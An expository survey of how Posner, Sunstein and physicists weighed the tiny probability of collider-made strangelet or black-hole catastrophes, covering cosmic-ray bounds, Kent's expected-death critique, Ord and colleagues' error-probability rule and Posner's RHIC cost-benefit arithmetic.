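# Law and Economics of Low-Probability Technological Catastrophe in the 2000s

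## The authors, the disasters and the basic concepts

Law and economics is the branch of legal scholarship that evaluates rules by their costs and benefits. In the 2000s a few American scholars in the field asked how the law should treat technologies and experiments with a tiny or unknown chance of causing disaster on the largest scale. Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein did most of the writing. Posner, a federal appeals judge who also taught law at the University of Chicago, published the book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and the papers *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) and *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008). Sunstein, a law professor at the same university, came to the subject from environmental regulation. He attacked the precautionary principle, roughly the rule "better safe than sorry", in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and the book *Laws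 of Fear* (2005). He then wrote about worst cases in the article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and the book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007).

By a catastrophic risk Posner meant one whose worst case could end advanced civilization or the human race.

### The collider scare and the disasters after it

The test case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory built on Long Island to smash gold nuclei together and briefly make the kind of matter that filled the universe in its first microsecond. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, traces the scare about the collider to a March 1999 article in *Scientific American*. Readers wrote in to ask whether the machine might alter nature beyond repair or make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the black hole, but mentioned a "speculative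 but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions would produce strangelets, small lumps of a new and stable form of matter. He added that a doomsday from strangelets was not plausible. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, Wilczek's attempt to calm fears about black holes seems to have started the fear of strangelets.

In July the London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". By then Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the risk. In September they reported that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster. Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, also concluded in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the machine was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". RHIC began operating in 2000.

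Physicists had faced a similar question once before, in the 1970s, when some at Berkeley wondered whether an accelerator there, the Bevalac, might make a dense form of nuclear matter that would consume the Earth. A committee met for a day and a half in January 1978, after experiments with lighter nuclei had begun, and decided that it would not. The director's office could not find the committee's one-page report when Kapusta later asked the laboratory for it.

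No catastrophe occurred at Brookhaven, and after his book Posner pressed his case with two smaller disasters. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed roughly 250,000 people, and he used it as an example of losses that policymakers ignore because the event is improbable or its probability is unknown. He acknowledged that the 2005 flooding of New Orleans fits this description less well. The Army Corps of Engineers had estimated its yearly probability at 0.33 percent, or almost 10 percent over thirty years. He used New Orleans to argue that a disaster can do enormous damage even with a death toll about 1/250 of the tsunami's. The flood also suggests that people may not act on a probability estimate even when they have one, which is a difficulty for Posner because his remedy relies on more numerical estimates.

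### Posner's four classes of catastrophe

Posner sorts catastrophes by cause into four classes and analyzes one example from each. In *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) found the book hasty and disorganized but thought its case for taking these risks seriously was persuasive.

His example of a natural catastrophe is an asteroid impact. A 10-kilometer asteroid strikes every 50 to 100 million years and would kill most or all people through fire, shock waves, tsunamis and years of blocked sunlight. Impacts of all sizes together average 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all from the largest and rarest strikes. His example of a scientific accident is a strangelet disaster at a collider.

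Posner's example of the unintended results of productive activity is climate change, but only in abrupt forms such as the loss of a major ice sheet, a shutdown of the Atlantic current that warms Europe, a runaway release of stored greenhouse gases, or even a sudden freeze. He thought the warming ordinarily projected at the time, 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, was too mild to justify the cost of preventing it. His example of the last class, deliberate catastrophe, is bioterrorism, in particular a smallpox or Ebola virus engineered to spread through the air, incubate for a long time and kill most of the people it infects.

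Posner excluded all the other disasters for one of two reasons. He considered earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of biodiversity too small. Self-replicating nanomachines and superintelligent machines were big enough, but he judged that they would need decades of further science before they became real threats. He did not apply the size test very strictly. Parson points out that Posner estimates the loss from abrupt climate change as a permanent 20 percent cut in economic output, which is so far short of the end of civilization that it is hard to see how it met the test.

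### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

The nuclei of ordinary atoms consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays into the lighter two. Under great pressure, perhaps in the cores of neutron stars, up and down quarks can turn into strange quarks. Identical quarks cannot share a state, so crowding forces up and down quarks into states of higher energy, and the total energy falls if some of them become strange quarks. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the resulting "strange matter" might have less energy than ordinary matter even after the pressure is gone. Ordinary nuclei would then have a lower-energy state available but could not easily reach it, because many quarks would have to change at once, and changing only one or two raises the energy.

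The four physicists whom Marburger appointed, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a dangerous strangelet, and give reasons to doubt each:

1. Strange matter has to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Searches had turned up no sign of any.
2. Very small lumps have to last long enough to come to rest in surrounding matter, because a collision can make only small ones. Surface effects probably make small lumps fall apart.
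3. A collision has to be able to make one. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so physicists have compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace.
4. The stable form has to carry a negative electric charge.

The fourth condition takes a little arithmetic. An up quark has charge +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so a lump with $n_u$, $n_d$ and $n_s$ of them has charge

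$$Z = \frac{2n_u - n_d - n_s}{3}.$$

Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have a total charge of zero. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. A positively charged strangelet is harmless because it repels the surrounding nuclei, which are also positive, and attracts electrons to form an unusual kind of atom.

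The conditions also conflict, because stronger forces between the quarks would favor strange quarks and push the charge negative, but would also tend to break the lump apart. A negative lump is also harder to make because it needs more strange quarks. In a lump of 60 quarks with equal numbers of up and down quarks, a charge of +4 takes 12 strange quarks and a charge of −1 takes 22.

Even if RHIC made a negative strangelet, it would have to survive the collisions that slowed it down, which *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* counts as a separate requirement. If it did, a nearby nucleus, being positive, would capture it. The strangelet would absorb some of the nucleus's protons and neutrons, release energy, and become larger and positive. It would then absorb electrons until its charge was negative again, and another nucleus could capture it. Larger strangelets capture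 electrons faster, so the growth would be exponential. The growth would continue only if the stable form stayed negative at each new size. In that case, the Earth would become a ball of strange matter about 100 meters across, which, Parson adds, would immediately explode like a supernova.

Jaffe and colleagues name several ways the growth might stop: the lump might reach a stable, positively charged form, have no stable size within reach, or shatter from the energy it releases. They concede that nobody understands the theory of quarks well enough to confirm any of these. They base their confidence on the earlier steps and on the Moon's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson put the steps as a chain of "ifs", which *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reproduces. They judged that strangelets, which no one has observed, could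 conceivably exist, but that they were unlikely to form stable lumps and exceedingly unlikely to be produced at RHIC.

### Why people ignore such risks

Few citizens could follow that argument, which Posner considers part of the reason catastrophic risk is neglected. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005), a note on Posner's book, collects his reasons. Posner argues that people readily dismiss the dangers of science because it has made them better off, and that its vocabulary baffles them. He cites surveys in which only a third of American adults knew what a molecule is and 39 percent thought astrology was scientific. He also argues that the public has lost patience with warnings because earlier ones proved wrong. His example is the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned in January 1991 that oil fires in the Gulf War could bring crop failures like those of 1816, the "year without a summer".

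A more general difficulty underlies these. Posner argued that people can't take an event seriously when it has no historical record from which to judge its frequency, even though disaster films let anyone picture the end of the world. He attributed this to limited attention, which goes where something triggers it, rather than to stupidity or irrationality.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff was unconvinced by much of Posner's treatment of the psychology. His review, *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), says that Posner's conclusions often did not match Fischhoff's own reading of the research, and that Posner seemed to give strong and weak sources the same standing. It also makes a more damaging objection, asking how Posner can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how large they are. Showing neglect requires some estimate of how much attention the risks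 deserve, which psychology can't provide and which Posner looked to economics for.

### The basic concepts

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Posner supposes that a tsunami as bad as the one in 2004 comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, or an expected 2,500 people a year. That figure should be compared with the yearly cost of protection. He argues that, by this test, sirens and public education would be worth their cost, but moving people away from most coasts would not.

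To compare deaths with dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people accept for a small risk of death, divided by the risk. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, gives the example of workers who each earn $600 extra for facing a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed. Ten thousand such workers collect $6 million and can expect one death, so the value is $6 million. The Environmental Protection Agency was then using about $6.1 million. The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling, whose book *Priceless* Sunstein reviews in the same essay, object that many workers don't know the risks they run and have few other jobs to choose from, so their wages don't reflect an informed, free choice to accept risk for money.

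Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money, weighting each by its probability. A rule that costs $100 million a year and will probably save 25 lives passes if each life is valued at $6.1 million, because the benefit is then about $152 million. Sunstein notes that an agency's honest estimate may range as widely as 0 to 80 lives, with a best guess of 25. If the rule saves no lives, it has costs and no benefit.

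Many of the gains lie in the future, so analysts reduce them by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At 7 percent, the rate American agencies had long used, $1,000 in twenty years is worth about $260 today.

All of this assumes that probabilities can be assigned. Economists speak of risk when they can assign them and of uncertainty when they can't. Asteroids are a case of risk, since astronomers can count the objects and date the old craters. No comparable record exists for strangelets. A case can also move between these categories. Fischhoff recalls the travelers who drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Driving was far more dangerous according to past statistics, but a reasonable person could believe then that the statistics for flying no longer applied.

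### The case against the precautionary principle

One European response to uncertainty was the precautionary principle, a family of rules that don't require estimates of probability. Under these rules, a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protective measures. Many Europeans wanted strict limits on genetically modified crops on this ground, before anyone had shown that the crops do damage. Sunstein counts versions of the principle in at least fourteen international documents, and they vary considerably in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, precautions should be taken whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and whoever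 proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

Posner complained that the principle is "too squishy" to decide anything. He offered a modest version of his own, which holds that people in rich countries gain so little from further wealth that it will seldom justify an added risk of catastrophe. Parson, who reports both the complaint and the proposal, thought Posner's version barely less squishy than the original.

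Sunstein objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle on logical grounds. He writes that it "leads in no direction at all" because there are risks on every side of a decision. Nuclear power is one of his examples. A government that bans it as a precaution will probably burn more coal or gas, which also threatens health and the climate, so the principle both requires the ban and forbids it.

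Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give useful guidance only because people consider only some of the risks involved, which he attributes to five habits of mind. People mind losses more than they value equal gains. They imagine that nature is benign and that danger comes from human meddling. They fear risks that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. They also miss the side effects of regulation.

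Several of these habits produce too much fear of remote dangers, whereas Posner complains of too little. The two accounts can be reconciled. As Parson reads the research, people tend to ignore very small probabilities unless the risk seems dreadful, unfamiliar or beyond their control, in which case they overestimate it. People ignored the risk of an asteroid strike and, for one summer, overestimated the risk from the collider. Both men wanted to correct such errors with cost-benefit analysis, and Posner expected it to justify more protection, including controls on greenhouse gases.

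The charge of incoherence has little force against the Rio version, which removes an excuse for delay and already allows for costs. Sunstein acknowledges that the principle can prompt governments to act on problems they have neglected, and he cites a volume of case studies in which they acted too slowly, including on asbestos. The charge is also weaker when the dangers on one side are much greater than those on the other. Closing a collider, for example, would mean losing some knowledge and some jobs, but it is hard to name a threat to health that it would create. However, judging that one side's dangers are greater requires weighing their size and likelihood, and the strong principle doesn't explain how to do that. By 2006 Sunstein was proposing narrower precautionary principles, one for irreversible harms and one for catastrophic ones.

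## Estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened

Weighing a collider's dangers against its benefits requires the probability of a disaster, but there is no record of a strangelet disaster from which to estimate it. Physicists partly made up for this by using evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei and other particles from space. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon, the planets and one another for billions of years, and some of those collisions resemble the ones in an accelerator. If none of them has destroyed anything, the chance of disaster in a single collision must be small.

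The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this reasoning in 1983 to assess a different risk, vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Hut and Rees counted about $10^{47}$ natural collisions of heavy nuclei at RHIC's energies, all near enough and early enough that the effects of a disaster would have reached us by now. If $N$ comparable natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance per collision is probably below about $1/N$, so an experiment with $n$ collisions carries a total risk below about $n/N$. RHIC's planners expected $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions in ten years, which puts the risk of vacuum decay below $2 \times 10^{-36}$.

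### From the Moon and the stars to a number

Strangelets are harder to rule out this way because it is less clear which natural collisions are comparable. Jaffe and colleagues, the Brookhaven team, started with the Moon, which has no atmosphere and plenty of iron on its surface. They calculated that iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei there about $6 \times 10^{10}$ times a second, at energies at least as high as those of the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator. That is about $10^{28}$ collisions over five billion years, and the simple ratio would put RHIC's total risk below $2 \times 10^{-17}$.

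That ratio does not account for a difference in speed. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris keeps moving. A strangelet moving at more than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up against other nuclei before it stopped. The team therefore assumed that a strangelet was a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC, which weakened the bound to $2 \times 10^{-11}$ over ten years.

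The bound also assumes that iron makes strangelets about as well as gold does, and that AGS energies make them about as well as RHIC's. The team had reasons for both assumptions. In almost every model they knew, strangelets became harder to make as the energy rose. A skeptic who rejects the energy assumption can count only cosmic rays with the equivalent of RHIC's energy, which weakens the bound to $10^{-5}$. Rejecting the assumption about iron instead, and counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold, weakens it to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Rejecting both assumptions gives a bound of 1, which rules nothing out.

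Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, accepted these restrictions and also assumed that strangelets are produced only nearly at rest relative to the center of the collision. Under that assumption, the Moon's survival is not evidence of safety. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would come to rest in interstellar gas, end up in a new star and convert it to strange matter, probably in something like a supernova.

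Their calculation goes as follows. Let $p$ be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet.

1. Over ten billion years, cosmic-ray collisions would leave about $10^{-41}p$ strangelets in each cubic centimeter of the galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun gathers its gas from about $10^{57}$ cubic centimeters, so its chance of containing a strangelet is about $10^{16}p$.
3. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose about $2.5 \times 10^{16}p$ stars a year.
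4. Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, and would have noticed if strangelets added half as many again. So $p$ must be below $10^{-19}$.

RHIC would make about $2 \times 10^{10}$ collisions a year, which puts the yearly risk below $2 \times 10^{-9}$, or 1 in 500 million, and the ten-year risk below $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Under the pessimistic assumption that strange matter consumes stars too slowly to look like supernovae, the bound is a hundred times weaker.

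This argument also has a gap, which Jaffe and colleagues described. If strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star can form, those in space would vanish harmlessly, while one at RHIC would have time to come to rest and start growing. The Moon argument doesn't have this gap, since a strangelet there would have as much time to grow as one at RHIC. To get around both bounds, a pessimist has to assume short-lived strangelets and also one of the assumptions that defeats the Moon argument. The Brookhaven team considered such combinations contrived. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more ways around the bounds, some new, though he noted that none weakens the theoretical case against strangelets.

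### The published bounds and Posner's figure

Some of the published figures are per year and others cover RHIC's planned ten years, so they are easy to confuse. The Brookhaven team also tightened its figures between the first version of its report in 1999 and the revision in 2000. The first-version figures below come from *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent.

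| Upper bound on the risk | Over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, first version: tightest | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Brookhaven, first version: middle | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Brookhaven, first version: loosest | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Brookhaven, revised: tightest | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 500 billion |
| Brookhaven, revised: middle | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
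| Brookhaven, revised: loosest that gives a limit | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Dar and colleagues: main bound | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 million |
| Dar and colleagues: slow conversion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |

Posner settled on an annual risk of 1 in 10 million. Parson describes this as an interpolation between the two teams' figures, and Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, an article in the Harvard student newspaper, calls it a midpoint that Posner adopted for the sake of argument. The figure is consistent with a simple average, since the mean of 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500 million is almost exactly 1 in 10 million. (Parson attributes the 1 in 5 million to an early Brookhaven draft, but it matches the revised report.) Hemel takes Posner's figure as the risk per decade, which would make the annual risk ten times smaller, but in the cost calculation that Parson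 reproduces, Posner applies it to every year of operation.

Averaging the two numbers is hard to justify. Both are upper limits, so if both are valid, the lower one is the better limit. If one depends on a bad assumption, averaging doesn't correct the error. The average also depends almost entirely on Brookhaven's number, which is so much larger that the average is about half of it whatever the smaller number is. Kent stresses that a bound of this kind gives no information about the actual risk. The evidence is consistent with a risk of zero, and if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. Posner's 1 in 10 million is therefore best treated as a number for trying out a method.

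### Kent's objection

The physicists thought that even upper limits on the risk settled the matter, but Kent pointed out that they had plainly misjudged what those limits implied. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, yet a risk of 1 in 500 million a year adds up over that period to about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. Kent also considered it a mistake for the first Brookhaven version to call its two weaker bounds, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000, "a comfortable margin of error".

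His main objection is an expected-loss calculation with the loss counted in deaths. Multiplying the ten-year bound of Dar and colleagues by the six billion people then alive gives

$$(2 \times 10^{-8}) \times (6 \times 10^{9}) = 120.$$

So their main bound, which sounds tiny, only rules out an expected toll of more than 120 deaths. Brookhaven's loosest revised bound allows 60,000 expected deaths, and its tightest allows about one eighth of a death. Kent doubted that even that toll was negligible.

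Kent appealed to risk aversion to explain why expected deaths matter even when by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Risk aversion is the preference for a certain loss over a gamble with the same average loss, and people show it when they buy insurance. Anyone who is risk-averse about human lives should regard a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent was confident that no government would have authorized RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and he guessed that most people would put the acceptable number at ten or fewer. De Rújula, who led the European panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

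Kent also compared the bounds with an existing safety rule. Britain's radiation authority wanted the yearly risk from serious natural accidents at a nuclear waste site kept below one in a million. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same caution to the deaths of six billion people gives a limit of about $10^{-15}$ a year for a global catastrophe, and counting future generations would make it far stricter. This comparison is less convincing than the one with 120 deaths, because radiation rules are notoriously cautious and a rule for a waste site doesn't show what risks people would accept in exchange for the benefits of other activities.

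Kent reports that some people objected in discussion that he counted costs and ignored benefits. He granted this in part, but said it didn't affect his argument about the 120 deaths, because his guess about what a government would authorize already took RHIC's benefits into account. Others thought such strict limits would stop much of ordinary life. He answered that nobody had yet given an example, and that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk.

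One reply that circulated at CERN and Brookhaven was the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent thought this irrational because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

Nobody had agreed on an acceptable level of risk in advance, and there was little precedent. The closest was a remark that the writer Pearl Buck attributed in 1959 to the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton had reportedly decided during the Second World War that the atomic bomb project should stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million, and calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that would yield such a figure, and Hans Bethe, who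 had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up. Kent wanted acceptable limits settled before experiments began, and the arguments handled by experts with no stake in the result.

### The reply from theory

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven team withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. In the revised report, Jaffe and colleagues say that they rely on the physics and that the cosmic-ray bounds are not central to their case. They add that an assumption can invalidate a bound without making dangerous strangelets any more likely.

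In one calculation, the team estimated how often collisions would produce the 60-quark strangelet with a charge of −1. A collision makes about one deuteron, the nucleus of one proton and one neutron. In data from the AGS, each additional proton or neutron made a lump about 50 times rarer, and the team assumed that each strange quark made it another five times rarer. Adding 18 particles to the deuteron and accounting for the strangelet's 22 strange quarks gives a rate of about one such strangelet in $10^{46}$ collisions, or a chance of $2 \times 10^{-35}$ over RHIC's lifetime. The team considered even this a large overestimate, because it assumes that the particles always rearrange themselves into strange matter once they come together. A more speculative process, in which a hot plasma sheds other particles and leaves strange quarks behind, would not follow this rule, but the team found that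 it fitted the existing data poorly.

Harvard physicists whom Hemel asked took the same view. One of them, Gary Feldman, said the risk was so close to zero that comparing it with the benefits did not help. If he is right, Kent's figure of 120 deaths and Posner's average are both irrelevant.

Kent called reliance on theory defensible, but said the laboratory had originally made a different case to the public. He understood that the government had authorized RHIC on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek new approval on the revised one. In October 2002, two years after the revision, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original. Kent also warned against simply adding the bounds to the theory as a second argument for safety. The bounds rely on assumptions about how strangelets form and travel, so a serious error in the theory could undermine both.

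### The bias of survivors

The Earth's long survival is poor evidence that disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only find themselves in a place that has not yet been destroyed. If vacuum decay sterilized a typical neighborhood of the universe every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would still look back on a long, safe past, as people on Earth do. The same bias affects RHIC's safe record since 2000.

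The bias affects some evidence more than other evidence. Observers could survive the destruction of a distant star, so the bias has little effect on the supernova count of Dar and colleagues. It could have more effect on the evidence from the Moon's survival, because if the Moon's conversion to strange matter ended in an explosion or sent strangelets toward the Earth, no observers would survive to record it.

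To get around the problem, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilizing disasters strike regions of space at random, with an average wait of $\tau$, a region survives for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-t/\tau}$. When $\tau$ is short, few regions last long, and nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they ruled out values of $\tau$ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 percent confidence, because the Earth would then be surprisingly late. That allows roughly one natural disaster per billion years. The Brookhaven report had put the natural rate of such events at no less than a thousand times the rate from accelerators, so they put the accelerator risk below $10^{-12}$ a year. By Kent's multiplication, that limit corresponds to 0.006 expected deaths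 a year.

Kent disputed both steps in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's late formation gives no information about the rate. The argument works only if a disaster can also ruin a region before its planets exist, which a passing asteroid or a stray strangelet would not do. Vacuum decay would, so the argument holds up better for that danger than Kent allows. Tegmark and Bostrom also need the formation date most for vacuum decay, since they cite surviving planets and very old stars as evidence against the other dangers.

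His second objection is harder to answer. The factor of a thousand depends on the Brookhaven team's preferred assumptions, and under more cautious ones it is only ten. To claim a bound of $10^{-12}$, Tegmark and Bostrom would have to show that the probability of the cautious assumptions being correct is far below $10^{-12}$, which nobody had done.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

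Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this difficulty into a general rule. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives its probability on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the soundness of the argument. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The report gives only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The first term is then about $10^{-9}$ and the second is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

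A one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific argument is seriously flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish errors in the theory, in the model built on it and in the calculation. Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. They count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the argument has about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. If the yearly chance of disaster were even one in a million when the argument is wrong, the second term would be $3 \times 10^{-9}$, more than the published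 bound of $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

A mistake in most estimates could as easily have made them too high as too low, but correcting an estimate that is already close to zero can hardly lower it and could raise it a lot. One objection is that the rule would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the rule to their own method. If there is a 90 percent chance that the method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

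Nobody knows how to estimate $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and almost any conclusion can be reached by choosing a suitable value for it. The Brookhaven team could fairly reply that it is very small, because a mistake in a safety argument does not create a strangelet. An error in the supernova calculation, for instance, would leave all four conditions for a dangerous strangelet as unlikely as before. An error in the theory of quarks would be worse, because physicists' reasons for doubting those conditions come from the same theory. The rule is therefore most worrying when the whole safety case depends on one assumption, and much less so when a report has several arguments that could fail only for different reasons.

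### The Large Hadron Collider

The LHC, which started in 2008, raised the problem again at higher energies. Dar and colleagues had already considered ALICE, its experiment with heavy nuclei. Under their worst-case assumptions, the safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller than RHIC's because comparable cosmic rays are much rarer. This raises the upper bound on the annual probability of disaster from 1 in 500 million to about 1 in 10,000. They advised improving the bound or relying more on theory. They also noted that the margin grows by a factor of about 100 billion if iron nuclei make strangelets as readily as lead nuclei do.

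By then most of the public worry had moved to black holes. Physicists expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a predicted process that nobody had observed. Some had also proposed using accelerators to test that prediction, and critics asked how it could then guarantee safety.

The main answer to fears about black holes made by colliders was a 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which Ord and colleagues summarize. Giddings and Mangano first argue that such black holes would evaporate rapidly under several different physical theories. If they didn't evaporate but kept their electric charge, matter would slow them down, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. For colliders to pose a danger that cosmic rays don't, black holes would have to shed their charge quickly, and black holes that can do that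 should probably also evaporate.

The last and longest part supposes that the black holes are stable and neutral anyway. In some versions of gravity with extra dimensions, such a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last. In the versions where it would take less time, cosmic rays would also have made black holes, and white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to have captured them. Those stars would then have died far younger than the ones astronomers observe.

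Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. Ord and colleagues admired how each argument serves as a backup if the one before it fails, but still thought the LHC's safety case should not be the last word. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the case had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without an argument. The assumption may not be so bold for a mechanism that needs several unlikely things to be true at once. But they were right that nobody had made the argument, and they suggested that making it would take expertise beyond theoretical physics.

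*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had still not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Mangano had spoken at Oxford of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. The article objects that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself. In Ord and colleagues' formula, $10^{-40}$ is a value for $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound. Lowering it further would not change the second term, which covers the case where the argument is unsound.

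## Posner's collider calculation and the price of extinction

Kent had multiplied the physicists' bounds by the number of people alive. Posner then converted the expected deaths into dollars so that he could compare the risk from RHIC with the collider's cost and the value of its research. He found a slightly negative net benefit and concluded against building it.

### The calculation step by step

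Parson and Sunstein both report the calculation, which covers ten years of operation.

1. A strangelet disaster would kill six billion people. Posner doubles this to allow for people who would never be born, and values each life at $50,000. Twelve billion lives at that price come to $600 trillion.
2. At a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss is $60 million a year.
3. Posner discounts at 3 percent. Ten equal yearly sums are then worth $(1 - 1.03^{-10})/0.03 \approx 8.53$ times one of them, so the risk costs about $510 million in present value.
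4. He guesses that the research is worth $250 million a year, or about $2.13 billion over the ten years.
5. Building and running the collider costs $1.7 billion. That leaves a gain of about $430 million before the risk and a loss of about $80 million after it.

Posner gives rounder totals, a gain of $400 million and then a loss of $100 million. The two reviewers report different costs, $1.1 billion in Sunstein's review and $1.7 billion in Parson's. Sunstein also gives benefits of $21.1 billion, so his figures can't produce a $400 million gain. The benefits figure looks like a misplaced decimal point, since ten years of $250 million have a present value of $2.1 billion. Subtracting costs from that leaves $400 million only with Parson's figure.

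The calculation values each life at $50,000, so it assumes that each living person would pay half a cent a year to eliminate a 1-in-10-million chance of death. For six billion people, that comes to $30 million a year, and doubling it to account for future people gives $60 million.

### How easily the verdict changes

The collider fails the cost-benefit test by about $80 million on a project costing $1.7 billion, and the benefits and the probability are both guesses. It would pass if the probability were 1 in 12 million a year instead of 1 in 10 million, or if the research were worth $260 million a year instead of $250 million. If Posner had not doubled the death toll in his estimate, the risk would cost about $256 million and the collider would pass by more than $170 million.

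RHIC had already been running for four years when Posner's book came out, so the construction money had been spent. A decision in 2004 about whether to keep it running should have left that money out, and doing so could easily have made up the $80 million.

Posner's estimate of the benefits is the weakest number in the calculation. Nobody had tried to put a price on them, and he called his figure of $250 million a year a "wild guess". Sunstein agrees that it is wild, because basic research is so hard to value. Parson notes that Posner says later in the book that the true value might be near zero or even negative. Others might put it at $1 billion a year. If the benefits are below about $200 million a year, the collider loses money even if it is perfectly safe, so the risk makes no difference to the decision. If they are $1 billion a year, the collider is worth running unless the risk is above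 roughly 1 in 750,000 a year. Posner's risk estimate changes the result only if the benefits are between about $200 million and $260 million a year, a narrow range that includes his guess.

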